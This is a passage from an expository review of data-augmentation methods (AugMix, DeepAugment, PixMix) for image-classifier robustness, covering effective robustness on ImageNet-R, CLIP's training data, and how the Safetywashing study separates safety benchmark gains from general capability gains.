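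Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their analysis, and the results partly support the reply. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave effective robustness on ImageNet-R of 10.2 points for a ResNet-50 and 11.2 points for a ResNeXt-101. Few other models trained only on ImageNet did as well. Across all non-standard models, effective robustness on corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-R (0.35), but the correlation was 0.76 in the group that includes the augmentation methods but not adversarial training.

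On ImageNet-C, the combination also gave the ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 14.2 points, compared with 13.3 for a ResNet-50 trained directly on four of the test corruptions. But Taori and colleagues found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2.

### A rough line for renditions

The published errors in the DeepAugment paper are enough for a rough version of this calculation, which appears in neither paper. The clean and rendition errors cover the same 200 classes. A standard ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of the photographs and 63.9% of the renditions, and a ResNet-152 misclassifies 6.8% and 58.7%. The line through these two networks on the logit scale is

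$$\text{logit}(\text{rendition accuracy}) = 1.356 \times \text{logit}(\text{clean accuracy}) - 3.902$$

AugMix's clean accuracy is 92.9%, which has a logit of 2.571. The line gives 1.356 × 2.571 − 3.902 = −0.416, which corresponds to a rendition accuracy of 39.8%, or an error of 60.2%. AugMix's actual error is 58.9%, 1.3 points lower than predicted.

| ResNet-50 training | Clean error | Rendition error, predicted | Rendition error, actual | Gain beyond prediction |
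|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 7.1% | 60.2% | 58.9% | 1.3 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 62.1% | 57.8% | 4.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 64.3% | 53.2% | 11.1 |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 67.9% | 58.5% | 9.4 |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 7.0% | 59.7% | 62.8% | −3.1 |

AugMix reduced the rendition error by 5.0 points, but better clean accuracy predicts most of that reduction. The combination's clean error was slightly higher than the baseline's 7.9%, so clean accuracy explains none of its gain. The result of 11.1 points is close to the 10.2 that Taori and colleagues obtained from their much larger set of models.

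A line through only two networks gives imprecise predictions. A standard ResNeXt-101 does 2.1 points worse than the line predicts, so AugMix's 1.3-point gain is within the ordinary variation between networks. The gains from DeepAugment and from the two methods combined are larger than this variation.

Style transfer gains almost as much as the combination by this measure, partly because it made the network worse on ordinary photographs, which lowered the rendition accuracy predicted for it. Adversarial training is a more extreme case, since it more than tripled the clean error, to 25.1%, and raised the rendition error to 68.6%. The line, extrapolated far beyond the two networks that define it, predicts a rendition error of more than 90%, so a network that is worse on both tests appears to have an effective robustness of over 20 points.

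For real blur, the same calculation shows robustness rising by more than clean accuracy predicts: 1.5 points more for AugMix, 3.3 for DeepAugment and 7.6 for the two combined. These figures are less reliable because the blur test is small and the published clean errors include classes that the test does not.

### What each side established

Taori and colleagues showed that a good average score on corruptions does not make a network generally robust. In the DeepAugment paper's own tests on storefronts and fashion photographs, augmentation also helped little beyond its effect on ordinary test images. But Hendrycks and colleagues showed that training on synthetic changes can improve results on real images by more than clean accuracy predicts if those images differ from the training set in texture or sharpness.

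The two sets of results are compatible because "natural" describes where the test images come from, not how they differ from the training images. A drawing of a dog and a new photograph of a dog are both natural, but only the drawing has the unusual surface detail that AugMix and DeepAugment prepare a network for. *CNS-Bench* (2025) points out that many renditions in ImageNet-R also have heavily altered shapes and perspectives, so a gain on this test is not purely a gain in robustness to changes in style.

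*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) later tested segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, on street scenes. It also found a very strong correlation between performance on synthetic corruptions and performance on real bad weather and darkness. But the paper did not subtract what each model's clean performance predicts, so some of the correlation may arise because better models do better on both tests.

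### Larger models and more training data

Larger networks reliably do better on shifted images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNets with 50, 152 and 500 layers and found mCEs of 80.6%, 74.0% and 68.5%. In the AugMix paper, the method lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6% to 68.4%, so on this test it helped about as much as using ten times as many layers. The larger ResNets are also more accurate on clean images. Across their whole collection of models, Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture did not substantially improve robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts.

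More training data of the same kind also raises robustness only as much as accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues trained networks on between half and one thirty-second of ImageNet's images, and others on subsets of its classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change.

Training on larger, more varied datasets was the only approach that gave effective robustness on several natural shifts, but the gains on ordinary photographs were small and inconsistent. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, and several networks pretrained on Instagram photographs gained about 1.5. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google dataset showed no gain (−0.2 points).

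On renditions, the effect of extra data ranges from none to very large. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K left a ResNet-50 below the rough line described above. Pretraining on Instagram photographs more than halved a ResNeXt-101's rendition error, a much larger gain than DeepAugment and AugMix gave it. In Taori and colleagues' analysis, the best model with extra data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points on ImageNet-R.

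The Instagram images probably included many renditions, so this result does not show that the network can generalize from photographs to drawings. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor Taori and colleagues could inspect the images to check.

### Removing renditions from web data

The same doubt applies to CLIP and similar models. According to *GRPO-TTA* (2026), a medium-sized CLIP model correctly classifies 66.7% of ImageNet's test photographs and 74.0% of ImageNet-R. A standard ResNet-50 scores 76.1% and 36.1%. ImageNet-R is easier because it has fewer classes, but CLIP's advantage on it is still very large for a model that is less accurate on ImageNet.

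Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tested the explanation directly by training CLIP without renditions. They hand-labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M, a set of 200 million web images with near-duplicates removed, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They then used most of these labelled images to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the dataset. By a strict count, at least 7.9% of the dataset's images were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images.

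The researchers then trained the same CLIP architecture from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of natural images and seven test sets of renditions.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.6% | 40.7% |

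Removing renditions from the training data nearly halved accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on natural images. After the researchers removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets, accuracy on renditions was 17.8% without renditions in training and 39.6% with the random sample. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs would not remove the loss.

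The model trained only on natural images matched the effective robustness of the ordinary CLIP models on shifted photographs but fell far below it on sketches and other renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes to renditions about as well as models trained on ImageNet.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers seemed to show the opposite, because CLIP still did well after they removed the training images most similar to the test images. But the new classifiers detected about 11 million renditions still in that training set, so removing near-copies of the test drawings was not enough.

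However, the model does not need drawings of every object. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained smaller CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles and tested them on sketches.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and other styles, such as clip art and paintings, but no sketches | 30.1% |
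| All styles, including sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles, without any sketches, provided about 40% of the total gain. It did not help with every style, and even varied training failed on very simple line doodles. DeepAugment may help with renditions similarly, by varying the appearance of objects without showing the network any drawings.

Kempf and colleagues found that adding sketches of some classes to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the other classes, to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched. When the added sketches instead showed objects that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%.

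### How the choice of baseline changes the result

Effective robustness is also harder to interpret when models were trained on different data. ImageNet's test photographs come from the same source as an ImageNet network's training images, but CLIP's training images come from elsewhere. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is therefore lower than its general ability would suggest, which lowers the robustness predicted from that accuracy and makes CLIP look more robust by comparison.

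Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of baseline can reverse the ranking. Measured against ImageNet accuracy, CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr images, looked more robust on ImageNetV2 than ImageNet networks. Measured against accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC, they looked less robust. Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from both clean accuracies, $x$ and $y$, at once:

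$$\text{logit}\,\beta(x, y) = w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b$$

With this prediction, CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images had an average effective robustness on ImageNet-R of −0.7 points, down from 9.5. The two accuracies together explained 98% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, while ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22%. For OpenCLIP models trained on much more LAION data, effective robustness fell from 39.8 to 7.5 points.

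This agrees with the experiments that removed renditions. A test set drawn from LAION presumably contains renditions too, so accuracy on it already reflects some of what a model has learned about them. The method requires knowing what each model trained on, so it can't be applied to models whose training data is private.

None of this affects the comparison between a standard ResNet-50 and one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, because both learned from the same photographs.

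### Real cameras and pretrained models

Two experiments in one paper had opposite results on whether these augmentations help with changes in lighting and camera settings. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them with the lights on or off and with many combinations of exposure settings. The resulting test set, ImageNet-ES, contains real changes in brightness, noise and sharpness.

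The first experiment fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. Adding AugMix and DeepAugment to simple color changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on the camera images from 50.4% to 49.1%. Fine-tuning partly on real camera images, without color changes or the two augmentations, gave 55.8%.

The second experiment compared networks that others had trained. Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50, trained with both augmentations, classified 61.4% of the camera images correctly, compared with 50.2% for a standard ResNet-50. Clean accuracy explains little of this, since a ResNet-152 was more accurate on the original pictures (87.6% against 87.0%) but classified only 54.3% of the camera images correctly.

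The amount of training may explain the contradiction. The fine-tuning used only about 1,000 original images, whereas full training with DeepAugment uses 3.8 million. Baek and colleagues also list the augmented network as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which would make the second comparison less fair, but Taori and colleagues treat the DeepAugment networks as trained only on ImageNet. Ordinary networks vary a lot on this test too. EfficientNet-B3, a small network without either augmentation, reached 66.2%, and the largest web-trained models reached nearly 80%.

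Few studies test these augmentations on models pretrained on large datasets. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) reports that fine-tuning with AugMix or RandAugment generally raised accuracy on both familiar and shifted images, and more so when there was little training data. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) compares seven pretrained models on five datasets and likewise finds that ordinary training with augmentation is hard to beat if the pretrained model suits the task.

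The benefit can also be close to zero. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on wildlife-camera images reached 72.0% accuracy with basic augmentation and 72.2% with AugMix. Starting from a network pretrained with AugMix gave 71.6%, although that network was 1.4 points more accurate on ImageNet. A small Vision Transformer lost 0.9 points when AugMix replaced basic augmentation in fine-tuning. All of these networks are much smaller than the largest CLIP models, on which AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix remain largely untested.

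## What the results say about safety research and capabilities research

If a method makes a classifier more robust and more accurate on ordinary images, work on it could count as safety research, general AI progress or both. Hendrycks and several co-authors have proposed that safety research should improve safety by more than general progress would. AugMix, DeepAugment and PixMix meet this standard for corrupted images, where they raised accuracy far more than on clean ones. They meet it much less clearly for anomaly detection. Researchers disagree about whether robustness belongs in a separate safety field.

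### Capabilities externalities

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme events. It focuses on problems that greater capabilities may worsen, or that will probably become harder for other reasons. Robustness is one of its four research areas, and calibration and anomaly detection fall under another, monitoring.

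This definition does not settle how to treat a method that improves both safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) address that case in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They use "general capabilities" to mean such things as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and sequential decision-making. They regard the overall effect of capabilities on safety as mixed, because more capable models may make fewer mistakes but can also do more damage if someone misuses them or loses control of them. They call a gain in capabilities that results from safety work a "capabilities externality".

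Hendrycks and Mazeika consider better anomaly detection a clearer improvement in safety when the new model is no more capable in general than the old one. A model that improves in both respects may simply be a better model. They recommend measuring a method's effect on both a safety metric and a correlate of general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy, with the aim of improving the "safety-capabilities ratio". More cautious researchers can also check that capabilities hardly changed.

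The ratio is a figure of speech, because the paper gives no formula for it and the two quantities have no common unit. Taken literally, it would be infinite for any method that improved safety and left accuracy unchanged. The paper also includes a more usable version of the idea, which is that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default.

Some researchers object that certain safety problems can only be studied in more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important safety problems can be studied without more capable models, and that plenty of other people already work on capabilities.

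### Measuring the overlap with capabilities

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general capabilities. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. For language models, their method has three steps:

1. Put the scores of $m$ models on $b$ capabilities benchmarks into a table $B$, and rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1.
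2. Find the first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model $i$ is then $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capabilities scores and the scores on a safety benchmark.

The capabilities score for chat models comes from 12 benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The first principal component of the benchmark results explained 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. For image classifiers, ImageNet accuracy replaces the capabilities score.

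The Spearman correlation compares rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capabilities and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 80%. Ren and colleagues call correlations below 40% low. For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models.

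Rank correlation does not measure the size of the differences between models. It would be 100% even if each more capable model were only a tenth of a point safer, so a high correlation does not mean that capability gains will soon make models safe enough.

### Why the Brier score and RMS calibration error differ

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study were highly correlated with capabilities. For calibration, the result depended almost entirely on the metric. The table gives the correlation between calibration and accuracy on the same dataset, with signs set so that a positive value means more accurate models are better calibrated. MMLU is a set of exam questions in many subjects.

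| Metric | Image classifiers, ImageNet | Chat models, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 15.2% | 20.1% |

The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a refinement term, which usually shrinks as accuracy rises. A classifier that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time has zero calibration error but a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A classifier that is always 100% confident and is right 95% of the time has a calibration error of 5% but a much better Brier score, 0.05² + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.05.

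Large improvements in calibration can have little effect on the Brier score. PixMix lowered a ResNet-50's RMS calibration error on clean ImageNet photographs from 5.6% to 3.6%, which by itself lowers the Brier score by 0.002. For a classifier that is equally confident in every prediction, raising accuracy from 76% to 77% would lower the score's refinement term by 0.005.

The correlation for RMS calibration error is not always as low as it is on these two datasets. Among chat models, it was 47.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. After temperature scaling, the correlations on three language datasets ranged from −8% to 31%. RMS calibration error is therefore much less correlated with accuracy than the Brier score is, but not always independent of accuracy.

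### Fixed tests and adversarial attacks

Ren and colleagues found a similar split in adversarial robustness. They conclude that static tests, which use fixed sets of difficult examples, mostly measure capabilities, while dynamic attacks do not.

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 97.9% |
| ANLI | reasoning questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
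| AdvGLUE | language tasks with altered wording | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | similar tasks with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| GCG | harmful requests with an optimized suffix | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | harmful requests in human-written templates | −31.4% |
| PGD | ImageNet pictures with small computed changes | −41.8% |
| TAP | harmful requests rewritten by another model | −42.8% |

The distinction between static and dynamic tests does not fully explain these results, because the three jailbreak tests also used prompts prepared in advance rather than new attacks on each chat model. The first four tests also differ from the jailbreak tests in rewarding correct answers to hard questions rather than refusal.

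The result for PGD (projected gradient descent) depends heavily on which networks were in the sample. Most were ResNets adversarially trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy more, so we would expect a negative correlation in this group. The correlation does not show that ordinary networks become easier to attack as they become more accurate. In the PixMix paper, a weaker attack reduced the accuracy of every ordinary ImageNet network to zero, which would leave no differences among such networks to rank.

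Ren and colleagues give no correlation between capabilities and scores on ImageNet-C or any other image-corruption benchmark. The correlation is probably high among ordinary networks, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found that better accuracy explained most of the progress on ImageNet-C from AlexNet to ResNet. *Safetywashing* also notes that this early work proposed metrics that controlled for capabilities, presumably including relative mCE, but that later researchers moved to evaluations that track capabilities more closely.

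### A benchmark's correlation and a method's effect

These examples from image classification show that a particular method may or may not improve both a safety measure and capabilities, regardless of whether the two are correlated across many models.

| Safety measure | Improved without higher accuracy | Improved with higher accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error on ImageNet-C, which probably tracks accuracy across models | DeepAugment and AugMix together | a larger ResNet |
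| RMS calibration error, which mostly does not | temperature scaling | PixMix |

A benchmark's correlation with general capabilities therefore does not determine whether a particular method that improves the benchmark also improves capabilities. Ren and colleagues partly recognize this, noting that the Brier score may isolate calibration well when researchers compare techniques on a single model, although it mostly reflects accuracy in comparisons between models.

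They still consider the correlation important for two reasons. First, a norm of holding the model constant is easy to ignore, and a popular benchmark gives developers an incentive to report a larger model's score as safety progress. Second, if capabilities already improve a safety property, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that will remain as models grow. This second argument is strongest when the property improves quickly with capabilities, but a rank correlation doesn't measure how quickly it improves.

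### Later studies of safety benchmarks

Studies from 2026 suggest that these correlations can be unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, reports that one safety measure's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20. It also reports that an apparent trade-off between two safety measures (rank correlation −0.64 with seven models) disappeared with 18. Ren and colleagues' results for chat models come from at most 26 models, some of them different sizes from the same family, so moderate correlations may not hold for other samples.

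Safety benchmarks also often rank the same models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that those for the same capability usually rank models similarly. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and safety detection often do not, and some have near-zero or negative correlations with others for the same concept. The paper cautions that a concept such as bias may have several parts, so low correlations do not make these benchmarks poor tests. A method's effect on "safety" therefore depends on the benchmark chosen, as it did for anomaly detection.

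A negative correlation with capabilities does not prove that a safety test is good either, because a model can look safe simply by being weak. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may rate worse than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help with harmful tasks, such as weapon design, that GPT-2 cannot do. Ren and colleagues found correlations with capabilities of −81% to −88% on tests of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

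*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, is more encouraging about targeted safety work. It concludes that capability and safety gains are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safe behavior reduced agents' vulnerability more than general scaling would predict.

### Applying the test to the three methods

The clearest case of robustness improving without clean accuracy is the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix, which made a ResNet-50 far more accurate on corrupted images but slightly less accurate on clean ones. Each method alone improved accuracy on both, so some of the robustness gain from each may come with better clean accuracy.

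Replacing a standard ResNet-50 with a standard ResNeXt-101 gives a rough estimate of this default improvement. In Taori and colleagues' measurements, the change raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and corrupted accuracy by 8.1, or about 2.5 points of corrupted accuracy per point of clean accuracy. At that rate, better clean accuracy would account for about 3.5 of the 9.2 points that AugMix gained on corrupted images and 1.5 of DeepAugment's 12.3. Most of AugMix's gain and nearly all of DeepAugment's are therefore beyond this default improvement.

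AutoAugment, which selects its operations for accuracy, had about the same clean error as PixMix in Hendrycks and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. But it lowered mCE by only 4.4 points, while PixMix lowered it by 12.4.

AugMix and DeepAugment do much worse by this test on newly collected ordinary photographs. In later studies, all three methods had small or mixed effects on anomaly detection.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues cite the papers on all three methods as examples of progress in safety that did not necessarily raise general capabilities. The corruption results support this, but the judgment is not independent, because Hendrycks co-authored all three method papers, the proposed test and *Safetywashing*. *Safetywashing* also warns against "safety by association", the habit of treating work as safety research because well-known safety researchers produced it.

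### Arguments over how to classify the work

Better clean accuracy can help a safety method gain acceptance. In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that practitioners may reject methods that markedly reduce performance under ideal conditions. Hendrycks and Mazeika judge that adversarial training improves the balance between safety and capabilities, because it makes models more robust while lowering clean accuracy. But they also note that most image classifiers in practical use are trained without it, partly because it lowers accuracy and requires more computation. A method with a small capabilities externality may therefore improve safety more in practice than one with none. This is a good reason to avoid losing accuracy, but a much weaker reason to seek large gains.

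Others see robustness as part of competence, with no need for a separate field. They argue that a driverless car that fails in fog is worse at driving, and that its maker already has a commercial reason to fix it. One version of this argument is that better generalization is the essence of intelligence. Ren and colleagues list it among several intuitive arguments that they consider unreliable without measurements.

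*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* offers a partial answer. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust, but argue that these incentives do not extend to rare events outside past experience, such as a stop sign printed on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. By this reasoning, the corruptions in ImageNet-C are a borderline case, because they cause large drops in accuracy but include everyday conditions, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression, that companies already have good reason to handle. Work on unfamiliar corruptions fits the argument for a separate field better, but AugMix and DeepAugment produced smaller gains on those corruptions.

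A small side gain also seems too little to turn a safety method into capabilities research. One project to make game-playing agents behave morally also made a widely used software library more efficient, but Hendrycks and Mazeika do not count this as a significant advance in capabilities because other tools already offered similar speedups. The same reasoning applies to AugMix and PixMix, whose gains of 1 to 1.5 points on ImageNet are well below the 4.7 points that torchvision's newer training recipe added to a ResNet-50.

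However, augmentation as a whole is a major source of capability gains. The PixMix paper cites evidence that it can raise the clean accuracy of leading models as much as making them ten times larger would.
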